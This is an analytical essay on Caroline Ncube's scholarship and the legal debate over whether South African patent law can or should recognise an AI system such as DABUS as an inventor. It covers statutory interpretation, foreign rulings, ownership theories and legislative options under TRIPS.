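# Caroline Ncube on whether patent law should recognise artificial intelligence as an inventor

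## What has Caroline Ncube written on AI and patents?

Caroline Ncube is a professor of law at the University of Cape Town who studies how intellectual property law, which covers rights such as copyright, trade marks and patents, can serve development in Africa. Since 2019 patent offices and courts have had to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can count as an inventor, and in July 2021 South Africa became the first country to issue a patent that named one as the inventor. Ncube has no known publication devoted to that question, and she does not recommend an answer to it in any of the statements discussed below. Her closest writings to it are a page in a 2021 book, where she sets out which AI output the law then protected, and two 2023 chapters written with three colleagues.

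### Inventors, patentees and machines

A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it, usually for twenty years from the application. In exchange, the applicant has to publish a description from which a skilled reader could reproduce the invention. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection, requires most member states to offer patents in all fields of technology. The invention must be new, have a practical use and involve an "inventive step", which means that a specialist would not have found it obvious. Patents take effect country by country, so the same application can succeed in South Africa and fail in Britain.

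The inventor is the person, or on some arguments the machine, that devised the invention, and the patentee is whoever holds the patent. When a chemist at a drug company devises a new compound, the chemist is the inventor, but the company is normally the patentee because the employment contract or the law transfers the right to it. The company's claim depends on the chemist's, so the inventor's name matters even to an applicant who cares only about ownership. South Africa's Patents Act 57 of 1978 uses the word "inventor" without defining it.

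AI complicates the question of who the inventor is. Suppose the chemist has a computer model rank ten thousand molecules, picks a handful and finds in the laboratory which of them treats the disease. That is an AI-assisted invention, one in which a human uses AI as a tool but still contributes enough to count as the inventor. An AI-generated invention is one that an AI system devises without such a contribution from a human. Actual cases may not fit these definitions neatly, since people still build the system, give it a task and decide which of its results are worth keeping.

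### The patent that named DABUS

DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience") is an AI system built by the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. Thaler filed patent applications around the world naming DABUS as the inventor. In South Africa, the application covered a food container and a flashing light meant to attract attention. The country's patent office, the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC), published the patent, number 2021/03242, on 28 July 2021. The patent named DABUS as the inventor, and the office granted it to Thaler, as Oriakhogba (2021) notes in *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia*.

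CIPC carried out only a formal examination, which checks that the application papers are complete. It did not carry out a substantive examination, which judges whether the invention is new, inventive and useful, and it did not publish a reasoned decision on what "inventor" means. The grant raised the question of AI inventorship in South Africa, but it is weak evidence of how a court there would answer it, and lawyers dispute whether the patent is valid.

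### A career in patents, copyright and development

Ncube's work on AI grew out of a longer interest in who benefits from intellectual property. She studied law at the University of Zimbabwe and at Cambridge and took her doctorate at Cape Town. According to *Prof Caroline Ncube*, a profile on the University of South Africa's website, she holds the state-funded research chair in intellectual property, innovation and development, and in 2024 she won a national award for distinguished women researchers. She has supervised 14 completed doctorates. She sits on an advisory council for the African Continental Free Trade Area, a project to create a single market across the continent, and helps lead Open African Innovation Research, an international network of scholars.

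Much of her published work concerns access. She has written on copyright and people with disabilities, publishing in neglected languages, indigenous knowledge, and patents in light of constitutional rights. Her earlier book, published in 2016, is about cooperation between African states on intellectual property policy and administration. She began writing about AI only recently and has written fairly little on it. In 2025 she moderated a panel at the World Intellectual Property Organization on synthetic media (pictures, sound and video that AI produces), but the panel was not about inventorship.

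### What the law protected in 2021

Ncube (2021) makes her most direct statement on AI-generated inventions on page 8 of her second book, *Science, Technology & Innovation and Intellectual Property*, which explains intellectual property to readers who may know little about it. She observes that animals and technology, including AI, are creating and inventing more often, and that national and international bodies were then at an early stage of discussing how the law should respond. She writes that the "prevailing position" was that the law protects human and technology-assisted output, but that protection "does not currently extend to technology-generated works and inventions".

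She distinguishes technology-assisted work, which has a human contribution, from technology-generated work, which has none. Her example from art contrasts a picture that a person makes using AI with one that AI makes without human intervention. Patent lawyers draw the same line between AI-assisted and AI-generated inventions. This distinction leaves open how much a human has to do. Someone who only typed a request, or only chose the best of a hundred results, has contributed something, but it is unclear from her example whether that is enough.

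Ncube is describing the law here, not proposing a change. The words "prevailing" and "currently" leave open the possibility that the law will change, but she does not say whether it should. She is also writing about intellectual property law in general. Early in the book she says she will not examine national law in detail, because her main subject is the African Union, the organisation of the continent's 55 states. She therefore does not interpret the word "inventor" in South Africa's Patents Act in this passage.

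Ncube already knew of DABUS when she wrote the passage. Her footnote to it cites the British office's refusal of Thaler's applications in December 2019, the European Patent Office's grounds for two refusals of January 2020, and an April 2020 report on a refusal in the United States. She dated her acknowledgements 9 November 2020, more than eight months before CIPC published its patent, so the sentence describes the position before the South African grant and cannot be a comment on it.

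The first source she cites in that footnote to support the view on page 8 is a chapter she wrote with Isaac Rutenberg, a former patent lawyer who founded a research centre on technology law at Strathmore University in Kenya. The chapter is about intellectual property and the technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for AI, robotics and related advances. It appeared in *Leap 4.0* (2021), edited by Mazibuko-Makena and Kraemer-Mbula.

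Ncube was interested in non-human creators before she wrote either text. After a macaque's photograph of itself led to a lawsuit in the United States, Ncube and Oriakhogba (2018), in *Monkey Selfie and Authorship in Copyright Law*, examined how courts in Nigeria and South Africa would have treated the case. They found that neither country's Copyright Act envisages an animal as author. Copyright is a separate branch of law with its own statute, so this finding can support a view about patents only by analogy.

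### Openness as the larger argument

Page 8 is a small part of a book that is mainly about openness, which Ncube uses to mean sharing knowledge and research outputs in support of sustainable development. This includes open science, open data and open access to publications. She wrote the book during the COVID-19 pandemic, and her central claim is that "fully or partially open approaches to knowledge appropriation will unlock significant value" and help African economies to recover and grow. Her publisher released the book free of charge, which she says was "critically important" to her given its subject.

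Openness rests on an idea that Ncube takes from the economist Leonardo Burlamaqui and others and calls knowledge governance. Burlamaqui wants intellectual property rules that favour the spread of knowledge over the owner's right to exclude others, which is usually seen as the law's purpose. Ncube adopts this approach and adds that developing countries have different priorities from rich ones, so they need rules fitted to their own circumstances, within the limits set by international agreements. By the United Nations count she cites, Africa had 33 of the world's 47 least developed countries in 2020.

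Ncube does not oppose patents, and she accepts that exclusive rights can help a product reach the market and spread widely. She reports case studies from nine African countries in which intellectual property played a positive part in collaborative work, provided that policymakers put the public interest first. She bases her legal argument on TRIPS. Article 7 states that intellectual property rights should contribute to innovation and technology transfer, to the advantage of both producers and users. Article 66.2 obliges developed countries to give their firms and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. In a 2013 article, which she quotes in the book, Ncube derived from these provisions a "public interest approach" that balances the interests of creators and users for the benefit of society as a whole.

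A reader could apply that approach to AI-generated inventions by asking what the public would gain from patents on them. Ncube does not do this on page 8, and the approach does not determine the result. A supporter of AI inventorship could reply that patents require owners to publish inventions they would otherwise keep secret, which is also a kind of sharing. The book offers a test of purpose, which is different from asking whether a machine has the right qualities to be an inventor.

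The question of who counts as an inventor also arises in Ncube's field when no machine is involved. The index has an entry for "community inventorship", which points to the pages on special protection for traditional knowledge. Such knowledge may belong to a whole community, with no single person to name as the inventor. Patent law's preference for identifiable individuals caused difficulties for African knowledge-holders long before it did for Thaler.

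### Machines as tools and as persons

By 2023 Ncube was writing about AI at greater length, with others. She edited an open-access collection of sixteen chapters with Desmond Oriakhogba, Isaac Rutenberg and Tobias Schonwetter, and the four co-wrote the first and last chapters. Those two chapters present joint views and don't identify which editor contributed what.

In the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*, Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues (2023) make a general case for African law on AI. They see great promise in the technology for agriculture, medicine and public administration, but they warn of biased decisions, invasions of privacy and a deeper divide between rich and poor countries. They quote an estimate of $91.9 billion for worldwide investment in AI in 2022 and give a figure of about $17.5 million for Africa in 2019, an enormous gap even allowing for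 the different years. They say that most books on AI and law deal with other parts of the world, so they ask what is particular to African countries, whether existing laws and policies are adequate and, if not, what should replace them.

The editors come close to discussing inventorship in a passage on research methods, where they write that AI continues to challenge "some foundational legal principles, such as ownership and personhood". Personhood bears on whether a machine such as DABUS can be an inventor, and ownership on how its builder could become the patentee. But the remark is an example in a discussion of how scholars study AI, and the editors do not say how the challenge should be resolved. A footnote to their definition of AI cites Oriakhogba's article "What If DABUS Came to Africa?", but only to explain what AI is.

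The editors come closer when they summarise a chapter by Chijioke Okorie, an intellectual property specialist at the University of Pretoria. Okorie distinguishes between AI as an object, a tool that humans use, and AI as a subject, which would be something like a person with a claim to the kind of protection humans have. In the closing chapter, Ncube and colleagues restate this distinction and describe AI as a subject acquiring rights, engaging in creative work or "taking inventive steps". "Inventive step" is a patent law term, and Thaler says he has built a machine that takes such steps.

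The editors report the idea without endorsing or rejecting it. They then turn, with Okorie, to whether African countries need intellectual property rights to encourage the development and use of AI systems. This is a separate question, because a state could refuse patents on AI software and still have to decide how to handle patent applications that include the software's output. The editors' own recommendation, at the end of the chapter, concerns the balance between protecting AI and leaving data open for others to use.

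The DABUS entry in the collection's index leads to a chapter on energy and mining by Kennedy Chege and Victoria Nalule, whose views are their own. Oriakhogba has also written two articles on DABUS, both as sole author. Oriakhogba's position could easily be mistaken for Ncube's, because Oriakhogba was a postdoctoral researcher at her chair, checked the references for her 2021 book and has published with her since 2018.

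## Can a machine be an "inventor" under existing law, and who would own its invention?

Under section 27(1) of South Africa's Patents Act, the inventor may apply for a patent, and so may "any other person acquiring from him the right to apply". Thaler applied as such a person, naming DABUS as the inventor, so his patent is valid only if both a machine can be an inventor and he acquired the right to apply from DABUS.

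### The wording of the Act

Commentators report the Act's pronouns differently. Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, quote "him". Mupangavanhu (2025), in *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law*, writes of "he" and "she" and infers that the Act recognises only humans as inventors. In the consolidated text that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes, section 27 uses "him". Some provisions that Parliament rewrote later, such as section 26, on inventions that became known before the application, use "his or her".

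The Act's use of "he" for an inventor is weak evidence either way on whether the inventor must be human. The Act uses "he" for almost everyone, including the registrar of patents, and South Africa's Interpretation Act of 1957 extends masculine words to women, as Thaldar and Naidoo point out. Mupangavanhu calls human inventorship "undeniably a statutory requirement", but the pronouns are too weak a basis for that claim.

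Other words in the Act support that conclusion better. "Any other person" implies that the inventor is a person too, and section 30(4) likewise requires proof of title from "any person other than the inventor". Section 63, on patents obtained by fraud, allows a fresh patent to the true inventor or "his assignee or legal representative", which implies that an inventor can sign away rights and can die. A company is also a person in law, so these phrases don't quite prove that an inventor must be human, but they still count against DABUS, which is neither a human nor a company.

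On the other side, the Act does not define "inventor", and section 25 sets out the conditions for patentability without mentioning how the invention was made. Mupangavanhu doubts that AI output could meet those conditions, because an AI system works from information already built into it. That objection seems too broad, since a molecule that nobody has described can be new even if a model trained on published chemistry proposed it.

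### Text, context and purpose

South African courts consider a word's context and purpose as well as its dictionary meaning. The leading authority is *Natal Joint Municipal Pension Fund v Endumeni Municipality* (2012), in which a pension fund claimed about 2.6 million rand from a municipality to cover a shortfall in one employee's payout. The result depended on an obscure proviso in the fund's regulations. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that judges reading any legal document should consider its language, context, apparent purpose and the background known to those who produced it, all together from the start. If more than one meaning is possible, they should prefer a sensible one to one that undermines the document's purpose. Field (2025), in *Endumeni and Water Trading in the Superior Courts*, describes this as the preferred modern approach to statutes.

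Both sides of the DABUS dispute can use the judgment. The court rejected the idea that judges should look for what Parliament intended, since legislators may never have imagined the case at hand. A footnote gives the example of courts applying statutes on horse-drawn vehicles to motor cars. So the fact that nobody in 1978 was thinking about inventive software does not fully answer Thaler. But the court also warned judges against replacing a statute's words with whatever they find reasonable, because that would "cross the divide between interpretation and legislation".

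Thaldar and Naidoo, who teach law at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, make the fullest case for reading "inventor" to include AI. They rely on purposive interpretation, reading a statute in light of what it is meant to achieve. The Act says little about its aim beyond providing for the granting of patents, so they take its purposes from the government's 2018 intellectual property policy, which lists innovation, technology transfer, research and economic growth among others. AI systems may now be able to invent on their own. Thaldar and Naidoo argue that allowing patents on these inventions would serve the listed purposes, and so "inventor" ought to include AI systems. They conclude that CIPC made the right decision, "whether intentional or not".

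Their choice of the 2018 policy is a weak point. They answer, fairly, that the purposes of patents are not tied to a date, but under the Endumeni approach judges should consider the background of the document itself, and a policy issued forty years later is poor evidence of that. And even if the Act's purpose does call for patents on AI-generated inventions, a court could serve that purpose by accepting a human as the inventor, without stretching the word to cover a machine.

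In *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application*, published on IPKat in August 2021, Chijioke Okorie accepts that AI systems have invented things and holds that naming a human for a machine's invention would be factually incorrect. But Okorie thinks the purposive argument is incomplete, because it addresses why the law provides for patents but not why the law requires applicants to name an inventor. One possible reason is to identify who answers for harm, or for choices made during the inventive process, and only humans can be held to ethical standards of that kind.

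Okorie offers this as a question, and it is doubtful as an account of patent law. Being named as an inventor doesn't normally make anyone liable for what a product does; liability falls on those who make, sell or use it. Okorie is still right to ask why inventors are named, because the Patents Act suggests a different purpose. The right to apply for a patent begins with the inventor, and anyone else who claims that right has to trace it back to the inventor.

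The grant settles little of this. In a 2021 article, Oriakhogba asks whether it "can stand judicial scrutiny" without a change in the law. Oriakhogba explains, in a passage that Mupangavanhu quotes, that CIPC usually ignores the qualifications of inventor and applicant during formal examination. A doubtful claim can therefore stay on the register until someone has a reason to challenge the patent. The commissioner of patents, a judge who hears patent disputes, considers those qualifications if someone applies to have the patent revoked. Under section 61(1)(a), anyone may do so at any time on the ground that the patentee was not entitled to apply under section 27. A company that Thaler sued for copying the food container could raise the same point in its defence.

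### Did a treaty tie the patent office's hands?

Thaler's application reached CIPC through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant file once and then pursue the application in many countries. Section 43F of the Patents Act gives the treaty and its regulations priority over the Act if they conflict. One possible defence of the grant is therefore that CIPC had no power to query the inventor's name. The application had already passed through the international stage with DABUS named as inventor, and Article 27 of the treaty forbids national offices to add their own requirements for an application's form and contents.

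Okorie's reading of the treaty regulations undercuts that defence. Rule 4.1 requires details of the inventor if the national law of any country covered by the application does, so the question still depends on South African law, which does not define "inventor". Mupangavanhu also reads the treaty as leaving inventorship requirements to each state, and finds no definition of an inventor in TRIPS or in the Paris Convention, the 1883 treaty on patents and trade marks.

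The Patents Act supports the same conclusion. For treaty applications, section 43F excludes subsections (1), (5) and (6) of section 30 but not subsection (4), so Thaler still had to prove his title. Article 27 of the treaty also allows an office to reject an applicant who does not qualify under national law because he is not the inventor. At most, the treaty explains why an official checking forms would have let the application through. Section 43F(4) applies the Act's ordinary provisions to patents granted by this route, with exceptions that do not affect revocation.

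### Rulings in other countries

Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled against Thaler, though under statutes that differ from South Africa's. The American statute, the clearest of them, defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that an individual is a human being. Because that ruling rests on the word "individual", it is of limited use in reading South Africa's Act, which doesn't contain the word. The court did not decide how much AI assistance a human inventor can use. In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its 2024 guidance on that question and returned to its usual test, under which a human must have conceived the invention and AI counts as a tool.

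The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications on the broader principle that being an inventor carries rights, which a machine cannot hold. Its appeal board upheld the refusals in December 2021. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person, and Japan's specialist intellectual property court ruled against Thaler in January 2025.

Australian law is the most relevant comparison for South Africa because Australia's Patents Act also leaves "inventor" undefined. Days after CIPC published its patent, Justice Beach of the Federal Court ruled for Thaler. Beach reasoned that refusing to recognise AI as an inventor would make its inventions unpatentable and defeat the Act's aim of promoting innovation. The judge also rejected the objection that invention is a mental act, saying that defining thought as something done in a human brain only avoids the problem by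 definition. Thaldar and Naidoo relied heavily on this judgment and wrote in November 2021 that it had "vindicated" CIPC. The Federal Court's full bench reversed the judgment in April 2022.

Thaldar and Naidoo presented Beach's judgment as independent support for their reading, but it has since been reversed in Australia and no longer provides that support. The reversal does not bind South African judges, who could still find Beach's reasoning persuasive.

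Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more accommodating in June 2024. As Mupangavanhu describes the decision, the applicant must name a natural person as inventor but may do so even if the AI made the main contribution. The patent office, in principle, has no duty to check whether the named inventor is correct. Applicants in Germany can therefore patent inventions that a machine largely produced, even though the law does not recognise the machine as an inventor.

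### How would a right get from a machine to its owner?

A machine has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights, sign a contract or go to court. Thaldar and Naidoo accept this. They describe DABUS as "a special species of legal object that has the ability to invent", which Thaler owns as he might own any other software. They then have to explain how Thaler acquired the right to apply for a patent.

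Following the Beach judgment, they base their explanation on the property law rule that the owner of a thing also owns its fruits, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. By this reasoning, Thaler owns the food container because it is the fruit of DABUS, which he owns. They add that the Patents Act requires proof of title, but not necessarily an assignment (a transfer of rights by agreement). The regulation that Okorie quotes accepts "an assignment or other proof, to the satisfaction of the registrar", so Thaler's ownership of the machine might seem to be enough.

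However, the same regulation applies "where the applicant has acquired a right to apply from the inventor", and section 27 has the words "from him". A farmer owns a calf because he owns the cow, not because he acquired title from the cow, which had none to give. If DABUS never held a right to apply, Thaler cannot have acquired one from it, whatever form his proof takes. Thaldar and Naidoo need a court to read "acquiring from him" as something like "acquiring because of him", which is far from the wording of the provisions.

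Treating an invention as a fruit is also problematic because an invention is not a physical object like a calf, but information that any number of people can use at once. The right to exclude them exists only because the state grants it. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's version of the argument in 2023, holding that the property rule covers physical things, not inventions.

Thaldar and Naidoo's best counter-example is an inventor who dies before anyone has filed an application. The estate can still apply, and it must name the inventor, who no longer has legal personality. This defeats the European Patent Office's principle if the principle means that an inventor must be able to hold rights on the day of filing. It does not help DABUS much, because the dead inventor held a right while alive, which the estate took over, whereas DABUS never had one. Section 59 of the Act allows patent rights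 to pass "by operation of law", without any agreement, but it refers to rights already "vested in a patentee or an applicant", so somebody has to hold the right first.

### What carries over from the monkey selfie?

In the monkey selfie case, an animal rights group claimed copyright on the macaque's behalf. Ncube and Oriakhogba rejected such a claim in their 2018 article, arguing that an author must be a human being or a corporation.

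Part of their reasoning depends on the Copyright Act and does not apply to patents. That Act defines the author separately for each kind of work, and the definitions refer to persons. The author of a photograph is the person responsible for its composition. The author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. So when a computer produces a picture, South African copyright law already provides for a human or a company to be the author. The Patents Act has no equivalent provision, and a judge who supplied one would come close to the legislating that the Supreme Court of Appeal warned against.

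Their other, more general ground is that South African private law separates legal subjects, which are humans and juristic persons such as companies, from legal objects, which are things. A right links a subject to an object. Since an animal is an object, it can't own copyright, sell it, leave it to heirs or sue over it. The same reasoning applies outside copyright, and to software as well as animals. Thaldar and Naidoo use the same division when they call DABUS an object.

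But the argument bears less directly on Thaler's claim than on the monkey's. The animal rights group wanted the macaque to own something, whereas Thaler wants the patent for himself and asks only that DABUS be named as the inventor. The argument defeats his claim only if the right to apply must start with the inventor, as section 27 provides. Ncube and Oriakhogba don't make this point in their 2018 article, which deals only with copyright. They quote another scholar's remark that AI could change our understanding of "what (rather than who) an author is", but don't develop it.

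They also borrow a test from the American copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg that would be useful in patent cases. The more a machine contributes, the more the supposed author has to show how her own part determined the result.

### A compound from a Cape Town laboratory

Suppose a publicly funded laboratory at a Cape Town university uses a foreign company's AI model to look for a malaria drug, and the model generates a compound that works.

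If a researcher shaped the result enough to count as its inventor, existing law works well. South Africa's 2008 Act on publicly financed research gives ownership to the recipient of the funding, so the university can apply for the patent. The researcher is entitled to at least 20 per cent of the university's first million rand in revenue from the invention, and at least 30 per cent of net revenue after that. Supplying the model does not by itself make the foreign company a co-owner. To co-own the invention, the company must have contributed resources and jointly created it, and there must also be a benefit-sharing arrangement and a commercialisation agreement. If the company paid the full cost of the research, the Act does not apply and the parties' contract governs instead.

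Now suppose the researcher typed a one-line request and the model did the rest. On Mupangavanhu's reading of the Patents Act, there is no inventor to apply for a patent or to pass on the right to apply, so nobody can apply. The university may publish the compound or keep it secret. It might name the researcher anyway, but section 61(1)(g) allows a patent to be revoked if the declaration contains a materially false statement that the patentee knew was false. That risk would be lower if a South African court followed the German approach and accepted a human name even where the machine did most of the work.

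On Thaldar and Naidoo's reading, the model is the inventor, and what it produces belongs to its owner, the foreign company. The university could apply for the patent only if the company's terms of use gave customers the rights to the output, which they may not do. Thaldar and Naidoo did not have to address this problem because Thaler both owned and ran DABUS. If a laboratory rents access to a foreign company's model, the reading most favourable to AI inventors would by default give the patent to that company.

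The university might answer that the *Intellectual Property Rights from Publicly Financed Research and Development Act, 2008* gives it everything that emerges from publicly financed research. That depends on whether the compound is "intellectual property", which the Act defines as a "creation of the mind" that the law can protect. One of the Act's stated aims is to reward "human ingenuity and creativity". If "mind" means a human mind, the compound falls outside the Act and the university has no answer to the company. If a judge read "mind" as generously as Thaldar and Naidoo read "inventor", the university would have a strong claim to the compound. But the Act, as published in the Government Gazette, defines a creator as "the person involved in the conception of intellectual property". No person would qualify, so nobody would receive the creator's share of the revenue.

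## What could legislatures do, and what would it mean for innovation in developing countries?

In the Cape Town example, the rights to the malaria compound could belong to the university, a foreign software company or nobody, depending on how a judge interprets a few words in two old statutes. Parliament could settle the matter by amending the Patents Act. It could require a human inventor and leave AI-generated inventions unpatented, let applicants name an AI as the inventor, treat the person responsible for the AI's output as the inventor, or create a separate right that lasts for less time than a patent.

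In a chapter of the 2023 collection, Okorie reports that Ncube and Rutenberg asked in their 2021 chapter whether the law should exclude AI-generated inventions from patents and whether it should revise the criteria for granting patents. They did not answer either question.

### The choice that TRIPS leaves open

TRIPS does not specify who may be an inventor. It mentions the inventor only in passing, in a provision that lets states require applicants to disclose the best way the inventor knew to carry out the invention. Mupangavanhu concludes that World Trade Organization members have "policy space" to decide whether to protect AI-generated inventions, and in what form.

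The TRIPS Agreement limits what legislatures can do. States must make patents available without discriminating between fields of technology or places of invention, and a patent must last at least twenty years. A country that treated AI-generated inventions as patentable like any other would therefore struggle to justify giving them only ten years of protection. A country could instead argue that nothing is legally an invention without a human inventor, which would put AI output outside these rules, but no World Trade Organization panel has ruled on that argument. The least developed countries, which do not include South Africa, have more freedom because they need not apply most of TRIPS until July 2034.

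African states have also negotiated the intellectual property protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, and the African Union adopted it in February 2023. Ncube and colleagues write that Article 17 obliges states to protect emerging technologies, through existing or new rights, and to promote access to them. Mupangavanhu quotes the article as providing that states "may" do these things, which would make them optional.

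Mupangavanhu also reads the article as covering AI-generated inventions. That reading seems too broad, because an AI system's inventions need not be emerging technologies even though the system itself is one. The invention in Thaler's patent, for example, is a food container.

### Four ways to amend the Act

An advantage of leaving AI-generated inventions unpatented is that anyone could use them. A South African manufacturer could make the malaria compound without asking for a licence. Parliament would need to do little more than define an inventor as a natural person.

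The main objection is that applicants would evade the rule. Some would name a researcher and not mention the model, while others would keep the result secret. Mupangavanhu reports that Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led the legal campaign for DABUS, argues that refusing to recognise AI makes the system less transparent and lets people take credit for inventions they did not make. The risk of secrecy varies a good deal between inventions, because a company can hide a manufacturing process for years but can't hide the shape of a food container it sells.

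If applicants could name an AI as inventor, with a human or a company as patentee, the patent register would be more accurate. But Parliament would still have to decide who owns the patent, and for South Africa that rule would matter far more than who is named as inventor. If the right went to the owner of the model, much of the benefit would go abroad. If it went to the user, someone might get twenty years of exclusivity for a one-line request. Companies could also override either rule in their terms of use, unless Parliament forbade it.

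Parliament could instead deem the person responsible for the output to be the inventor. This would follow the Copyright Act's approach to computer-generated works. It would also fit the 2008 Act on publicly financed research, since a university could again trace its claim to a researcher. Mupangavanhu comes closest to this option, calling the German approach "instructive" and suggesting that owners of AI systems list themselves as inventors while stating that the invention is AI-generated. Such a statement would not be a great burden, since the Patents Act already requires applicants to declare whether an invention draws on indigenous biological resources or traditional knowledge.

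Deeming puts someone who pressed a button on the same level as someone who spent years on a problem. Mupangavanhu acknowledges this earlier in the same article and calls it unfair to human inventors, but never quite reconciles that complaint with the article's conclusion. Parliament would also have to decide who is "responsible", since the developer, the person who typed the request and the employer who paid for access all have some claim.

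Shorter protection would suit inventions that cost little to make, because their owners need less time to recover the cost. Many countries already grant utility models, which are second-tier patents with easier requirements and a shorter term, and Ncube covers them in her 2021 book. But applicants would have no reason to admit that a machine did the work and accept ten years of protection when they could name a human and get twenty.

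Mupangavanhu also proposes that AI-generated inventions should meet separate and stricter criteria, to prevent a flood of "junk patents" on trivial results. But stricter criteria, like a shorter term, would reward applicants for concealing AI's role unless the patent office could find out how an invention came about.

Of the four options, deeming fits existing South African law best, but that does not show whether the country would benefit from more patents of this kind.

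### Does the incentive argument work for a country that imports technology?

Patents are supposed to encourage invention by letting owners recover what they spent. Mupangavanhu points out that an AI system needs no such encouragement, so the argument has to be about the people who develop, own and use it.

Foreign applicants file the large majority of South African patent applications. AI is at least as concentrated abroad. Ncube and colleagues report that North America, other rich regions and China dominate investment in it, and that the benefits have gone mainly to the global North. Foreigners would therefore probably also own most South African patents on AI-generated inventions.

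South Africa is also a small part of the world market. A Californian company deciding whether to run an expensive search for new drugs will look mainly at what it can earn in the United States, Europe and Asia, so South African law will hardly affect its decision. The incentive argument is therefore weak for this group of applicants, because South African patients and manufacturers would pay the higher prices that a patent allows and the country would get few additional inventions in return.

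A local start-up is a better case, because a patent at home might help it raise money, and an investor might well refuse to pay for development without one. But Parliament cannot create a right for the start-up alone, since TRIPS requires equal treatment of foreign applicants. Any benefit to local firms would come with a much larger number of foreign claims.

Lower invention costs weaken the argument further, though less so where development remains expensive. Mupangavanhu expects AI to reduce the cost of innovation processes. If a model can propose a useful molecule in an afternoon, society needs to offer less of a reward for proposing it. But society still has to pay for clinical trials, which cost far more than the search, and a rival could copy the results for free once the trials succeeded.

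According to Ncube's 2021 book, as Mupangavanhu cites it, innovation includes the development and commercial success of an invention, so an invention that never reaches users is not yet an innovation. Applied to AI, this distinction suggests that the case for a patent is strongest where most of the spending comes after the invention, as with medicines, and weakest where an idea costs little both to find and to bring to market. This is an inference that Ncube does not make in the passages cited.

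Mupangavanhu also cites the book on patent thickets, which are dense webs of overlapping patents held by different firms. Thickets can hinder software innovation because programmers build on existing code modules. A company that used AI to generate and file claims in bulk could make them much denser.

### The case for recognition

Supporters of recognition can reply that a country will discourage work on AI-generated inventions if it refuses to protect them. Thaldar and Naidoo base their argument on the 2018 intellectual property policy, in which the government said it aimed "to nurture and promote a culture of innovation" and to make local industry more competitive. Mupangavanhu adds that too restrictive an approach would discourage investment in AI and deprive the public of useful inventions.

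Patents do not necessarily bring local investment. A South African patent protects sales in South Africa wherever the invention was made, so a foreign company could hold hundreds of them without employing any researchers in the country. Parliament could not require local research as a condition of a patent, because the TRIPS agreement forbids discrimination by place of invention. Recognising AI as an inventor might attract investors who care about the South African market itself, such as firms working on diseases common in the region, but they are a narrow group.

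The other argument for granting patents is that the public gets disclosure of the invention in return. But a specification published in the United States or Europe can be read just as easily in South Africa, so South Africa gains knowledge from granting its own patent only when the applicant would otherwise have published nowhere.

Mupangavanhu raises a different doubt about disclosure, which is that nobody may be able to explain how a complex neural network reached its result. This "black box" problem is less serious than it sounds, because a patent description does not have to explain how the inventor thought of the invention. A chemist can fully describe a molecule and its synthesis without knowing why a model proposed it. The problem becomes serious when the invention is itself an AI system and its makers can't describe how it works.

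The 2018 policy also gives only limited support to recognising AI as an inventor, despite its general aims. Recognition would create a new class of patents, and the policy was written partly to stop weak patents from keeping medicines expensive. Its first phase dealt largely with public health and access to medicines, and in it the government planned to start examining the merits of patent applications.

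### What openness would add

Ncube connects openness and patents most directly in the section on access to medicines in her 2021 book. It covers India and South Africa's October 2020 proposal to the World Trade Organization to waive parts of TRIPS during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gives examples of proprietary and open approaches to protective equipment and ventilators. She also wants African states to align their intellectual property policies with their development plans and with Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term programme.

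None of this is about AI-generated inventions, so applying it to them is an inference. Applying Ncube's approach to the malaria compound would mean asking whether people who need the drug could get it and whether other researchers could build on it. One way to secure both would be to leave the compound unpatented. Another would be to grant a patent and rely on the exceptions that TRIPS allows, such as compulsory licences, under which a government lets others make a product without the patentee's consent. Her approach could support either course, since she accepts partly open arrangements, but it fits badly with any rule that automatically gives the patent to the model's owner.

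In their closing chapter, Ncube and colleagues recommend that African governments develop AI rules that suit local needs, through open consultation. They want lawmakers to learn more about how the technology affects each sector. They also want intellectual property law to balance protection, access and use, but say that rules promoting access and use "should be given pre-eminence" because the continent needs datasets to build AI. They call on investors and regulators to adopt a "public interest approach", a phrase close to the language of Ncube's earlier work.

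They favour none of the four options. Their preference for access gives some support to leaving AI-generated inventions unpatented, but it concerns AI technologies and data, and they also say that Africa needs "robust IP protections" for AI development. They do not want everything to be open either, and, drawing on another chapter, they recommend that indigenous communities control data about their own knowledge and be compensated when others make commercial products from it. An AI model trained on such knowledge could produce a patentable remedy, and leaving the remedy free for all to use would not by itself compensate the community.

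### Okorie's alternatives to protection

The phrase about robust protections comes from the editors' summary of Okorie's chapter, and it makes the chapter sound more favourable to new rights than it is. Okorie concludes that Africa should enable AI development "not necessarily with IPRs" (intellectual property rights). Okorie makes the same point by heading part of the chapter with an Igbo saying that someone who refuses to move cannot also refuse to get out of the way.

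Okorie begins with South Africa's National Development Plan, which aims to end poverty and reduce inequality by 2030. Given those aims, Okorie gives priority to how people can use AI as a tool in health, education, farming and government. Whether an AI can be an inventor is, in Okorie's view, a lower priority and a matter for legislative reform. Okorie cites a 2021 article by Ncube and O. Jegede to support the view that granting rights is not the only way to encourage innovation.

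The first alternative is better access to data. AI developers need large amounts of text, images and speech, much of it under copyright, and too little is available in African languages. Okorie discusses copyright exceptions as a remedy, including American-style fair use, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, offers a limited precedent. The court found the Copyright Act unconstitutional because it did not let people make accessible copies for readers with visual disabilities, and it added an exception for such copies.

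Broader exceptions would help a university in Pretoria build a language model for isiZulu, but they would also help a foreign company do the same without paying anyone in South Africa. This is a problem for Okorie's strategy, and the editors' concern for indigenous communities is one answer to part of it.

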